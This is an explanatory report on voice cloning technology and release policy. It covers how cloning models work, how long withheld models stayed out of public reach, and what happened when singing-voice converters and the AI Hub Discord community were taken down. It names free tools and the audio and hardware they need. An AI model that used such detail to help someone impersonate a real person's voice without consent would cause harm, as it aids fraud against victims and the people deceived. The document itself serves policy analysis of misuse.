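# Open release of voice cloning tools: its effect on misuse, and what staged release would have changed

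## What is a voice cloning tool, and what can its maker hold back?

Voice cloning means producing synthetic speech or singing that sounds like a particular real person. A cloning tool is a computer model trained on recordings of thousands of speakers. It has learned how human voices differ and can use this to imitate someone new. Since 2019, free cloning tools have spread through public websites such as GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, where they share trained models. Some tools need only a few seconds of sound to copy a voice.

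Makers of voice cloning tools have not agreed on how freely to release them. Some kept their models to themselves, some published everything but the part that copies a voice, and some published a model and then withdrew it. Whether these choices reduce harm or only delay it depends on what each maker held back, which is hard to judge without knowing how the tools work.

### From a recording to a new sentence

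Google researchers published the design that is still the easiest to follow. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of three neural networks, each trained separately.

The first network is the voice encoder, which researchers usually call a "speaker encoder". It takes in about five seconds of speech and outputs a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding. It was trained on 36 million short clips from 18,000 people, labeled by speaker but not transcribed. The network had to tell whether two clips came from the same person, so it learned to produce similar lists for clips of one speaker and dissimilar lists for clips of different speakers. The list therefore describes the voice and contains little information about the words or the background noise.

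The second network, the generator, takes the 256 numbers and the text, which the system first converts into speech sounds. It produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. A third network, the decoder, turns the spectrogram into an audible waveform. The decoder doesn't receive the 256 numbers because the spectrogram already contains the voice.

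Without the encoder, a user can no longer start from a stranger's recording. The other two networks still produce speech, but they need either a voice's numbers, if somebody already has them, or random ones. When Jia and colleagues fed the generator random lists that matched no one in the training data, they got the voices of people who do not exist.

The 2018 clones were recognisable but imperfect. Listeners rated how much each clone sounded like the real speaker on a five-point scale. For speakers outside the training data, the clones scored 3.28 on the better of two datasets, compared with 4.67 on the same dataset for two genuine recordings of one person.

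Newer systems keep the sequence and represent the voice in more detail. The model in *Voxtral TTS* (2026), from the French company Mistral, accepts between 3 and 30 seconds of audio and cuts it into 80-millisecond frames. The encoder converts each frame into 37 tokens, or entries from a fixed vocabulary. One token represents what the person is saying, and the other 36 represent how it sounds. Ten seconds of speech become about 4,600 tokens, and the generator produces more tokens to match them.

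Some models accept either kind of description. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a test of Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, describes a default mode that takes a recording with its transcript and another that takes only an embedding. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, compared the two approaches in their own model. On an automatic likeness score from 0 to 100, an embedding of just 192 numbers reached 81.2 and the token description 69.8. The score is a rough guide, since genuine recordings of the same people reached only 73.8. It seems to rise with closeness to the sample clip, and a real person's voice varies from one recording to the next.

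### Text-to-speech, voice conversion and the audio each needs

The systems above are all text-to-speech (TTS) systems, which turn typed text into spoken audio. In their survey *Voice Cloning*, Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) reserve the term "voice cloning" for TTS, but other researchers use it for any technology that imitates a speaker. The wider sense is more useful for a history of misuse, because the method of imitation makes no difference to the victim.

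Voice conversion software takes a recording of one person and makes it sound like another, with the same words and timing. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) explains that current systems use an encoder to separate the speaker's voice from what they say, replace that voice with the target's, and use a decoder to rebuild the sound. The result largely keeps the original speaker's pauses and emphasis, which typed text cannot supply.

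Singing-voice conversion also has to keep the melody. In *SYKI-SVC*, Zhou (2025) extracts the pitch curve of the original singing separately and gives it to the converter along with the words and the target's voice. According to *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025), converting singing is harder than converting speech because pitch, energy and expression vary far more, and because the output has to follow the notes while singers differ in how they deliver them. In the 2023 round of that research competition, no team's output matched the likeness of the real singers.

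Tools also differ in how they acquire a new voice, whether the user types the words or performs them. In zero-shot cloning, the encoder captures the voice from a short sample, and the model is not changed. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) puts the requirement at three seconds of audio. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on recordings of one voice. It takes more audio and time, though not always much more. Retrieval-based Voice Conversion (RVC), a free program that appeared on GitHub in March 2023, advertises good results from ten minutes of audio or less, according to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion-WebUI*.

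The commercial service ElevenLabs sells both methods. For instant clones, it recommends one to two minutes of audio but accepts ten seconds. For professional clones, it asks for 30 to 180 minutes of audio. Fine-tuning follows, which the company estimates usually takes three to six hours.

Either way, the user can end up with a file containing the cloned voice. A fine-tuned model is itself a file, and an embedding can be saved as one. Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, the manual for a small model from a Paris laboratory, includes a command that saves an embedding to disk for quick reuse. Someone who wants a celebrity's voice may not have to clone it if another user has already shared a clone.

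### Why the tools are dual-use

Jia and colleagues began their paper with people who have lost their voices. These patients cannot record an hour of training audio, but a tool that needs only a few seconds of old audio can restore their voices, which no earlier method could do. The paper also proposed speech translation that keeps the speaker's own voice. *Generative Adversarial Network based Voice Conversion* (Dhar, Jana and Das, 2025) also lists film dubbing and devices for people with impaired speech.

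Voice cloning is "dual-use" because the impostor and the patient both need a tool that can copy a voice from a short recording, with no way to get another from the speaker. The harmful use needs no extra feature that an engineer could leave out. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), the developers' report on a cloning model from November 2026, names three dangers: impersonation, synthesis of a voice without consent, and attempts to fool systems that identify people by voice.

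Many uses are harder to classify. Kyutai's list of projects built on Pocket TTS includes a screen reader and a program that lets players talk to *Hogwarts Legacy* characters who speak in the voices of their original actors.

### What a maker can publish or keep

A voice cloning system has several parts, and its maker decides whether to release each one. The most important are the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model.

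| Part | What an outsider gains from it |
|---|---|
| Paper | The method, which a team with data, computing power and skill can rebuild |
| Code to run the model | Little, without the weights |
| Weights of the generator and decoder | Speech in whatever voices come with them |
| Voice encoder | Cloning from any recording the user supplies |
| Training code | A quicker way to retrain or adapt the model |
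| Training data | The material to rebuild the model from nothing, or to study what went into it |
| Hosted access | Use of the model on the maker's computers and on the maker's terms |

A maker who releases only a paper still gives others information about how the model works. If the paper is detailed, it can shorten the replication lag, which is the time between the announcement of a withheld model and the appearance of a comparable open one.

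Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the possible combinations on a line with six positions, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. At one end is the fully closed system, which outsiders can't access at all. Next comes gradual or staged release, followed by hosted access, where people use the model through a website, and access through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model. With both hosted and API access, the model stays on servers that the maker controls. The fifth position is the downloadable model, where outsiders can get copies of the weights. At the other end is the fully open system, where the maker also releases everything else, including the training data. Solaiman argues that the closer a system is to the open end, the more easily outsiders can study and audit it, but the less power its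 maker has to control the risks.

Voice models fall all along this range. *Raon-OpenTTS* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is at the open end, with published weights, training code and a collection of 615,000 hours of English speech. In the paper's comparison of recent models, most of the others have public weights and private data. Qwen3-TTS is typical. Its developers released the models under a licence that permits commercial use but withheld the five million hours of speech used to train them. The CosyVoice 3 family includes a smaller version that anyone can download and a larger one that its makers withheld.

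The same comparison lists Voxtral TTS as a model with open weights, but Mistral did not release the part that clones voices. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model, warns that a user who supplies a recording gets an error message because the public files lack the encoder. The public version can speak in 20 preset voices, according to Mistral's download page, also titled *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. Customers who want another voice have to use Mistral's own platform.

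This is a partial release, in which the maker publishes a model without a component that some uses need. Kyutai did the same with an earlier, larger model and offered a library of ready-made voices instead. It said it did this to ensure that people clone voices only with consent. A maker can also withhold the encoder in order to sell it, and the published files would look the same.

Staged release means widening access in steps, with time between them to study misuse and prepare defences. The term goes back to OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Staged release is a schedule for moving along the line, although Solaiman treats it as a separate point on it. The schedule can be kept only if the weights stay secret until their planned release. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and release the weights later, but the weights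 leaked after 12 days.

A maker can also set conditions for downloading a model. On Hugging Face, users can download a "gated" model only after agreeing to share their username and email address with the maker, who may add further conditions. Hugging Face's *Gated models* mentions early access before a wider release as a common reason for gating. A copy of the download page for Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* shows that users must log in and accept terms that forbid copying a voice without explicit and lawful consent before they can get the version that clones voices. Solaiman calls gates on downloads unreliable, since anyone who gets the files can send them to others, but grants that they are some obstacle. Gating also gives the maker a list of the people who were granted access, though it doesn't show what they did with the files.

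A takedown is the removal of code, a model or a community from the service that hosts it, either by the owner or after a complaint. A fork is a copy of a software project that other people maintain and change separately. Permissive licences such as RVC's allow people to fork a project without asking permission, so many copies may still be online when its owner deletes the original.

### What changes once the weights are public

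Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call a model open if its weights are widely available, even if the maker keeps the data and the code and attaches conditions of use. They attribute five properties to such models, in comparison with closed ones:

1. More people have access.
2. Users can customise the model more deeply.
3. Users can adapt and run it on their own machines, without sending data to anyone.
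4. The maker cannot rescind access.
5. The maker cannot monitor or moderate use.

The first three properties help honest and dishonest users alike. A hospital can restore a patient's voice without sending the recordings to a company, and a fraudster gets the same privacy. Customisation can also add an ability that a model lacked. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), for example, gave cloning to a video generator that had no control over voices. These properties don't establish how much danger a release adds to what people could already do with other tools, which Kapoor and colleagues call its marginal risk. The last two properties matter most for the question of restriction because they determine what a maker can still do after a mistake.

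A company that hosts its model controls access to it and can switch it off the day it learns of a fraud. The maker of an open model can delete the files and ask the hosting service to block new downloads, but existing copies still work, and their owners can pass them on through file-sharing networks. Mistral's documentation page marks *Voxtral TTS* as deprecated since 31 October 2026 and points users to a successor, but this routine retirement doesn't affect the copies they already have. If a maker waits for evidence of harm after an open release before deciding whether to withhold access, it can withhold only the next model.

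Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where an open model can run: the user's own computer, a rented general-purpose server, and a service that specialises in hosting models. They see some chance of monitoring use only with the third, if the maker and the host cooperate. They were writing mainly about large models, and Solaiman pointed out that ordinary personal computers are unlikely to run these, which limits access for people without better hardware. This barrier mostly doesn't apply to voice models. Pocket TTS produces speech about six times faster than real time on two processor cores of a MacBook Air, and ZONOS3-Mini runs on a phone. Their users don't need a rented server, so there is no host that could help the maker monitor use.

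The lack of monitoring also makes misuse harder to investigate. A hosted service can keep records of the account, the uploaded sample and the text of each request, which investigators can compare with a fraudulent call. If the caller ran the model on a laptop, investigators have little more than the audio. A low number of reported crimes involving an open model is therefore weak evidence that few took place, and counts of cases by tool will tend to understate the misuse of tools whose makers keep no records.

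## How long did withheld voice models stay out of public reach?

Makers cannot recall published weights, so the strongest restriction is never to publish them. How much harm this prevents depends partly on how soon somebody else releases a model that does the same job. Five well-known cloning systems give a rough measure of that delay: Adobe's VoCo, Google's SV2TTS, Microsoft's VALL-E, Meta's Voicebox and OpenAI's Voice Engine. Their makers announced them between 2016 and 2024 and offered none for download.

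The replication lag is the time from a model's announcement to the release of the first usable weights for a comparable open system. Programmers often publish code within days of a paper, but that code can't clone a voice without trained weights. "Comparable" can mean that the open system uses the same method or only that it does the same job. For Voicebox, the choice of definition changes the lag by at least several months.

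### VoCo, SV2TTS and a student's thesis

Adobe demonstrated VoCo at its MAX conference in early November 2016. According to The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016), the software needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech to model their phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and could then speak any sentence the user typed in that person's voice. Critics immediately worried about recorded evidence, and Adobe answered that watermarks, hidden signals in the audio, would help show whether a recording was authentic. Adobe described VoCo as a research project and not yet a product, and never released it. That description, rather than the danger of misuse, is the reason on record.

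Other companies soon needed much less audio. In February 2018, New Scientist's *Baidu can clone your voice after hearing just a minute of audio* reported that the Chinese search company needed less than a minute. That June, Google's researchers needed about five seconds with SV2TTS, the three-network system that Jia and colleagues described. Google published the method but withheld the trained networks, and its reason for withholding them is not publicly known.

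Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège, made the first open copy of Google's SV2TTS for the thesis *Real-Time Voice Cloning* (2019), defended in late June 2019. Ecosyste.ms' *CorentinJ/Real-Time-Voice-Cloning* (2019) dates the GitHub repository to 26 May, while Synced's *Clone a Voice in Five Seconds With This AI Toolbox* (2019) dates its public release to June. According to Data Science Central, nobody had published an implementation before. SV2TTS therefore stayed out of public reach for about twelve months.

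Jemine trained the tool on less data than Google had used. The raccoonml project, which later trained one of the tool's three networks further, lists the public recordings Jemine used. Jemine trained the voice encoder on 8,371 speakers, less than half as many as Google, and the generator on 436 hours of speech. Jemine also added a decoder fast enough to work in real time, which Google's system lacked. By October 2024, GitHub users had forked the repository 8,767 times.

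Jemine's tool is also a reasonable candidate for the first open equivalent of VoCo, 31 months after Adobe's demonstration. The two tools had little in common except their purpose. Jemine followed Google's design, which nobody outside Google could have copied before June 2018. Most of the 31 months had passed by then, and Adobe's decision to withhold VoCo doesn't explain that part of the delay.

### VALL-E and its copies

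Microsoft researchers announced VALL-E on 5 January 2023. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, built it like a language model, which continues a text by predicting the next word. Theirs continues a recording:

1. A codec, a program that compresses sound, turns a three-second sample of the target's voice into tokens. Each second becomes 75 frames of eight tokens.
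2. The first network receives these tokens with the text to be spoken. It predicts the first token of each new frame, one frame after another. This token carries most of the information about the speaker.
3. A second network fills in the other seven tokens, which add finer acoustic detail.
4. The codec turns the tokens back into sound.

The voice carries over because the new speech has to fit the sample it continues. When the researchers hid the sample from the first network, an automatic score for voice similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

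When Microsoft withheld VALL-E, the public could already clone voices, though less well, with YourTTS, a zero-shot model whose weights Wang and colleagues downloaded for comparison. On audiobook recordings, listeners rated the likeness of VALL-E's clones at 4.38 out of 5 and YourTTS's at 3.45, while genuine recordings got 4.5. On a second set with more varied accents, VALL-E scored 3.81 and YourTTS 3.70, even though YourTTS had trained on most of those speakers and VALL-E on none.

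Wang and colleagues warned that people could use VALL-E to fool voice identification or impersonate a specific speaker. Microsoft's demonstration page, *VALL-E Family*, adds that a version for real-world use should include a synthetic speech detector and a procedure to confirm the speaker's approval. The risk of misuse seems to be the reason for withholding the model, though neither text states this explicitly.

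Copies of the code appeared almost at once. Ecosyste.ms' *enhuiz/vall-e* (2023) dates the first repository to 11 January, six days after the paper. The repository was no use for cloning because its demonstration model had memorised a single utterance. In October 2024 the project page still listed a proper model as "yet to come".

A second programmer, Feiteng Li, started a repository on 27 January and got further. Li trained a version on one graphics processor (GPU) with 24 gigabytes of memory, where Microsoft had used 16 GPUs, and posted samples of the results. Like Microsoft, Li would not provide well-trained models, "to avoid abuse", but the training code was free for anyone to use, according to Ecosyste.ms' *lifeiteng/vall-e* (2023).

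Training a good model was harder than writing the code. On 2 August, git.ecker.tech's *An unofficial PyTorch implementation of VALL-E* (2023) reported that work on a decent model was still under way and warned that others would need massive computing power.

Less than two weeks later, on 14 August 2023, another team released trained weights for their rebuild of VALL-E X, Microsoft's multilingual version of the system. According to GitHub's *VALL-E X* (2023), a user needs 3 to 10 seconds of someone's speech and a GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory, which almost all Nvidia cards have. The team included a graphical interface for people uncomfortable with code and chose the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. They credited Li's repository for the training code and did not publish their own because it was no different.

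So Li's published code helped others produce what Li had refused to provide. Once several people can rebuild a withheld model, it stays out of public reach only until the least cautious of them publishes it. In this case, that happened just over seven months after Microsoft's announcement.

The quality of the copy is harder to establish than its date. The project page has demonstrations but no listening tests to compare with Microsoft's. Replication remained difficult in 2024, at least for teams with little data. *VALL-E Revisited* (2024) describes an attempt to match VALL-E with datasets that were orders of magnitude smaller. Even judging how well training was going was difficult and required developing an accuracy measure.

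In June 2024, Microsoft researchers presented *VALL-E 2* (2024) as the first zero-shot system to reach human parity, meaning that its speech was on a par with real recordings in their tests. Microsoft called this system "purely a research project" too, and had no plans to put it into a product or widen public access. The seven-month lag is how long the public waited for some version of the first VALL-E. By the time such a copy is good, the developer of the original may already have a better model.

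### Voicebox and Voice Engine

Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 and withheld it, citing the risk of misuse. The open system closest to it in method is F5-TTS, from 2024. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the two together because both produce a passage of speech as a whole, while VALL-E's first network produces it step by step. Measured to the release of F5-TTS, the lag was between 7 and 18 months. But people who only wanted to copy a voice from a short sample, by whatever method, could use the open version of VALL-E X about two months after Meta's announcement.

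OpenAI's Voice Engine existed for more than a year before the public heard about it. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024) dates the first version to late 2022. OpenAI began using the model for ChatGPT's spoken voices in September 2023. In November it opened a text-to-speech service with six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor, but customers could not clone voices themselves.

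OpenAI had planned to offer its voice cloning feature to 100 developers on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by BGR, a technology news site. The company had already set prices, but postponed the launch.

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI announced instead that it would preview the model but not release it widely. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) gives the potential for misuse as the reason, especially in an election year. A few partners had been testing the model since late 2023. One was a hospital group whose doctors used audio from a school video to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. OpenAI required its partners to get explicit, informed consent from each speaker and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. It also barred partners from letting individual users create their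 own voices.

The announcement was meant to give others time to prepare. OpenAI urged banks, for example, to stop using voice recognition to give customers access to their accounts. But the open version of VALL-E X, which needed a shorter voice sample than Voice Engine, had already been online for seven months. Start-ups were also selling the same kind of service, according to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024). Voice Engine may well have sounded better than the free tools, but the public could not compare them.

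OpenAI now offers cloning under the name it had planned to use in March 2024, on newer models. In December 2025, Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, though only for eligible customers, who had to apply through OpenAI's staff. The documentation from late October 2026 keeps that limit. An approved organisation can create up to 20 voices from recordings, and OpenAI requires two recordings for each:

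- In the consent recording, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages. In English, the speaker claims ownership of the voice and consents to OpenAI's using it to create a synthetic voice model. Any departure from the script makes the request fail.
- The sample, of at most 60 seconds, supplies the voice to copy. The service rejects it if the speaker does not match the one who gave consent.

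These checks resemble the voice authentication that OpenAI recommended in 2024. Someone could in principle fake the consent recording with another company's cloning tool, and OpenAI cannot remove that weakness alone. The restriction on who may apply is a second barrier.

Every customer of OpenAI's API can also create a voice from a written description, without a recording. OpenAI's *Service Terms* forbid using this feature to reproduce a real person's voice without express consent.

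### The lags side by side

| Withheld system | Announced | Stated reason | First comparable open system | Lag | How comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoCo (Adobe) | Early November 2016 | Research project, not yet a product | Real-Time-Voice-Cloning, June 2019 | About 31 months | Same purpose, different method; needs five seconds of audio where VoCo needed 20 minutes |
| SV2TTS (Google) | June 2018 | None known | Real-Time-Voice-Cloning, June 2019 | About 12 months | Same design, encoder trained on fewer than half as many speakers |
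| VALL-E (Microsoft) | 5 January 2023 | Warning about impersonation, not expressly tied to the decision | Open version of VALL-E X, 14 August 2023 | Just over 7 months | Closely related design, quality uncertain |
| Voicebox (Meta) | June 2023 | Risk of misuse | F5-TTS, 2024 | 7 to 18 months; about 2 if any short-sample cloning tool counts | Same family of methods |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | 29 March 2024 | Risk of misuse, especially in an election year | Open version of VALL-E X, 14 August 2023 | None; the open tool came 7 months earlier | Same job from a shorter sample, quality uncertain |

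The lags look shorter over time, but five cases are too few to establish a trend, and the last two lags depend heavily on what counts as comparable. The starting dates are also uncertain because companies choose when to announce a model. Voice Engine's lag becomes roughly nine months if it is counted from late 2022, when OpenAI first had the model working. The table omits models that companies never announced.

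The end dates make the copies look better than they were. Reimplementations were often worse than the originals at first, and some never worked. The open version of VALL-E X got a new decoder two weeks after release to improve the sound, and an update in September made its output more stable. If "comparable" meant "equally good", most of the lags would be longer, but no known listening tests show by how much.

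The delay before an open copy appears is also different from the delay before misuse begins. Misuse may have begun earlier, because a fraudster needs only a model that will convince the victim, perhaps over a poor telephone line. During the seven months when VALL-E had no open equivalent, YourTTS was free to download, and commercial services such as ElevenLabs required no technical skill. Misuse may also have begun long after the open copy appeared, when somebody made it easy to use.

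### Why the copies came so soon

Detailed papers shortened the lags considerably. Jemine worked from Google's description of the three networks. The programmers who copied VALL-E had even more detail, since Wang and colleagues had listed the number of layers, the learning rate and the number of training steps. They also did not have to build the codec, because Microsoft's researchers had used EnCodec, which Meta had published on GitHub.

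The recordings were public as well. Microsoft trained VALL-E on LibriLight, a collection of 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. The collection has no transcripts, so the researchers generated them with a speech recogniser they had trained on another public dataset. Microsoft withheld the weights, so other teams had to repeat the work, but any team with enough computing power had access to everything it needed to do so.

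Computing power was the main obstacle, and programmers got around it partly by training on less data. Li used a single GPU where Microsoft used 16, but Li's instructions also use LibriTTS, a public dataset about a hundredth the size of LibriLight. The instructions show how cheaply someone could make an approximate copy in 2023. They are poor evidence that a full-strength VALL-E had become cheaper to train.

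Competition shortened the lags independently of copying. Baidu, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all had cloning systems within a few years of one another, and none could prevent the others from publishing a method or selling a service. When many teams are working on the same problem, the public gets access as soon as one of them gives its model away. VoCo had the longest lag partly because Adobe was early.

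Future copies could be harder to train from scratch because newer models use much more data. Chen and colleagues at Alibaba report that the early models in the company's CosyVoice series used roughly 170,000 hours of speech, while CosyVoice 3 used one million. Qwen3-TTS, also from Alibaba, used five million hours, about eight times as much as the public collection released with Raon-OpenTTS. Having less data may be a smaller disadvantage than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues found that the gains from more data were levelling off at a million hours, although their comparison was not controlled.

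### The position in 2026

Alibaba released the weights of its Qwen3-TTS models in January 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so the public did not have to wait for anyone to replicate them. The models speak ten languages and need three seconds of audio to clone a voice.

In *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, the programmer Simon Willison described using Qwen3-TTS to clone his own voice. He recorded himself reading the biography on his website, uploaded the 34-second clip to a free demonstration page and had the model read Alibaba's announcement in his voice. The two versions he looked at were downloads of 4.54 and 2.52 gigabytes. Willison concluded that anyone with a GPU and a few gigabytes of memory, or just a web browser, could now clone a voice.

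Some companies still restrict access to voice cloning, although anyone they turn away can download Qwen3-TTS. Mistral kept the voice encoder out of its public Voxtral TTS files two months later, and OpenAI still asks customers who want to clone a voice to contact its sales team.

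## What happened when singing-voice projects were deleted or taken down?

Unlike the voice models that Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI withheld, hobbyists' singing-voice converters were already public when the removals began. In 2023 and 2024, a developer deleted a popular converter, the chat service Discord closed a community of half a million people, and a paid website withdrew its imitations of some famous singers. After each removal, people could still get free software that did the same job, but not always as easily as before.

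### How so-vits-svc works

The deleted converter was so-vits-svc, a free program that makes a recording of one singer sound like another. Its developers started from VITS, a text-to-speech model, and fed it information from a recording instead of typed text. OpenI's *so vits svc*, a copy of version 3.0 on a Chinese code-hosting site, outlines the method:

1. A content encoder picks out the speech sounds in the original singer's recording, and a separate tool traces the pitch.
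2. The VITS network turns these into singing. The user has already trained it on the target's recordings, so the words and melody come out in the target's voice.
3. A decoder produces the waveform.

The encoder doesn't separate the words from the voice perfectly, so traces of the original singer can remain in the result. An option in version 4.0 reduces this by sorting the target's speech sounds into clusters and shifting the converted sounds towards them. A stronger shift makes the result sound more like the target but blurs the pronunciation. The developers thought half strength was usually enough.

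The program did not include any singers' voices. A user had to collect recordings of the target, cut them into clips of about 5 to 15 seconds, run several preparation scripts and then train a model. Users normally did this by fine-tuning a generic model, called the "starting weights". The OpenI copy links to a set of starting weights on Hugging Face. Deleting the code from GitHub could not remove starting weights on another site or voice models that users had already trained on their own machines.

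### The deletion and the rebuilt version

The original author deleted the GitHub repository on an unknown date. SvcDevelopTeam, the group that rebuilt it, wrote only that the author did so "for some reason". The author may have feared misuse, received a legal complaint or lost interest, and no known evidence favours any of these explanations. The deletion is therefore a poor example of a developer restricting a tool for safety, but it still shows what happens when the main copy disappears.

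SvcDevelopTeam uploaded all the files to a new repository. This erased the record of who had written what, so the group later added a list of earlier contributors, leaving out some who preferred not to be listed. A separate successor, so-vits-svc-5.0, now called whisper-vits-svc, had 2,495 stars and 908 forks by June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *whisper-vits-svc*. Stars are bookmarks by GitHub users, so they measure interest rather than use.

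The rebuilt version was online by 14 May 2023, when a user called RVC-Boss forked it, according to Ecosyste.ms. It is unknown whether the program had been missing from GitHub for weeks, for hours or not at all. The code survived in a copy on another host, OpenI, which someone had adapted so that people who trained a voice on OpenI's computers could download the result directly.

SvcDevelopTeam soon stopped work too. It had apparently archived its version by mid-May 2023. Archiving a project on GitHub freezes the files but still lets anyone download or fork them. The group later returned to make improvements, which SvcDevelopTeam's *SoftVC VITS Singing Voice Conversion* describes as a "limited time update", and then archived the project again. It gave no reason either time. SourcePulse's *so-vits-svc* listed 28,039 stars for the project in April 2026, about two years after the last change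 to the code. The project had gained 91 stars in the previous 30 days.

The archived project no longer offered support, but its page directed visitors to alternatives. SvcDevelopTeam recommended a fork with a "greatly improved interface" and another program that could convert a voice live, while stressing that it had no connection with the maintainers of either.

### Terms that nobody could enforce

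SvcDevelopTeam wrote that the program was meant to let the developers' favourite anime characters sing, and that any use involving real people departed from this intent. This wording does not ban such use, but the terms do forbid illegal, religious and political activities. They also require anyone who posts a converted video to disclose the conversion and identify the source of the original vocals. The group quoted Chinese legal provisions that protect a person's voice and reputation, and treated continued use of the program as agreement to its terms.

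The program runs offline and collects no data, so SvcDevelopTeam said its contributors "do not and cannot know" what people use it for. The group therefore disclaimed responsibility, saying that users alone had to get permission for the recordings they trained on and answer for the consequences.

The documentation for the fork that SvcDevelopTeam recommended omits the original project's statement about anime characters and its ban on political uses. A user who went straight to the fork might never have learned that the original developers objected to imitations of real people.

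### An easier version within a week

A programmer known as 34j created that fork on 15 March 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. The change log in so-vits-svc-fork's *SoftVC VITS Singing Voice Conversion Fork documentation* dates version 0.1.0 to 17 March and version 1.0.0 to 20 March, five days after the fork was created. At that speed, a developer who regrets a release has very little time to withdraw it before someone else controls a working version.

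The fork took much less work to use than so-vits-svc, whose users had to put downloaded files in the right folders and type commands to prepare the recordings, train the model and convert a song. 34j's fork had a graphical interface, downloaded the starting weights automatically and came with a single file that installed everything on Windows. Training was about twice as fast. The fork could also convert a voice live from a microphone, and 34j improved this feature on 21 March. People without a powerful graphics processor could train on Google's free cloud service.

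For people with no programming experience, these changes may well have mattered more than the original release. SvcDevelopTeam's version had a more prominent name and far more stars, but 34j's was the one an ordinary Windows user could install with a click.

By May 2024, the fork had 8,374 stars and 1,110 forks of its own. Ecosyste.ms' *so-vits-svc-fork* recorded 13,521 downloads in one month that spring, though some may have been automated. By then, 34j had done only maintenance for about a year. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics* listed 9,102 stars for the fork by September 2025.

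34j eventually declared the project unmaintained. In the notice, preserved in Trendshift's *SoftVC VITS Singing Voice Conversion Fork*, 34j explained that better alternatives had appeared within a year, that 34j lacked the skills, time and money for a planned redesign, and that a software library the fork relied on had changed its licence. 34j did not give misuse as a reason. 34j added that the voice-changer boom of 2023 was over and that many other developers had become less active. The notice ends with a list of alternatives, beginning with three versions of RVC.

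### From singing to speech: RVC and GPT-SoVITS

RVC (Retrieval-based Voice Conversion) had appeared on GitHub on 27 March 2023, 12 days after 34j created the fork. It also builds on VITS and needs training for each new voice, though its developers say ten minutes of audio can be enough. Retrieval is another way to stop the original singer's voice from leaking through. The program keeps a searchable index of speech sounds from the target's recordings. During conversion, it finds the entries closest to each incoming sound and blends them in.

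SvcDevelopTeam adopted this method in version 4.1 of so-vits-svc and found that it made pronunciation slightly clearer than clusters did, but slowed conversion. Programmers in this field borrowed from one another's public code, so an improvement to one tool could soon reach the others, and the shared knowledge remained when a single repository was removed.

RVC also kept attracting interest after its development slowed. In March 2025, four months after the last change to its code, it had 28,260 stars, according to Ecosyste.ms. By late October 2026, Star History's *RVC-Project/Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion-WebUI* listed it with about 38,900 stars and 5,300 forks.

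RVC-Boss, the account that forked so-vits-svc in May 2023, also publishes GPT-SoVITS, which extended easy cloning from singing to speech. Users type the words instead of supplying a performance to convert. The project advertises few-shot cloning, which means training on a very small sample, here one minute of someone's voice. Good First Issue's *RVC-Boss repositories* lists it with 57,476 stars, about twice as many as the rebuilt so-vits-svc, and a last change on 30 April 2026.

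People kept working on tools like so-vits-svc after it was deleted. The deletion may have delayed some of that work, but nobody can know what the same programmers would have done if the original repository had stayed online.

### The complaint about AI Hub

The music industry first complained about songs. In April 2023, a track that imitated Drake and The Weeknd spread on TikTok, YouTube and other services. Universal Music Group, which works with both artists, argued that training AI on its artists' music violated copyright law and asked whether platforms wanted to be on the side of artists or of "deep fakes, fraud and denying artists their due compensation". Major social media sites removed the track, presumably after takedown requests. Music Business Worldwide's *RIAA asks Discord to remove ‘AI Hub’ server hosting copyrighted songs* doesn't name the software behind the imitation, so it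 isn't evidence that the makers used so-vits-svc or RVC.

The next dispute concerned AI Hub, a Discord server (an online community) whose members exchanged guides, advice and finished models, including voice models of Bruno Mars, Rihanna and Stevie Wonder. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), a trade group for record companies, wrote to Discord on 26 May and 12 June 2023, asking it to disable the server. On 14 June the RIAA filed a subpoena, a legal demand for information, to obtain the names, addresses and other details of particular members.

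The RIAA complained about recordings rather than imitations. Stereogum's *RIAA Demands Discord Reveal Members Of Popular AI Vocals Server* quotes the first letter, in which the RIAA called the server "dedicated to infringing our members' copyrighted sound recordings". The files were collections of complete songs by Mariah Carey, 50 Cent, Shakira and others. Quartz explained that members used them to train voice models. The takedown request did not list the voice models, and Music Business Worldwide could not tell whether the RIAA considered them illegal too.

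At first, Discord removed some of the files and links but left the AI Hub server open, according to CMU's *AI Hub on Discord goes offline* (2023). The server had just over 80,000 members at the time of the RIAA's first request, about 142,000 in June, and more than 500,000 when Discord closed it in early October. Publicity from the dispute may have attracted some of the newcomers, but the server was already growing quickly, so its growth doesn't show that the complaint backfired.

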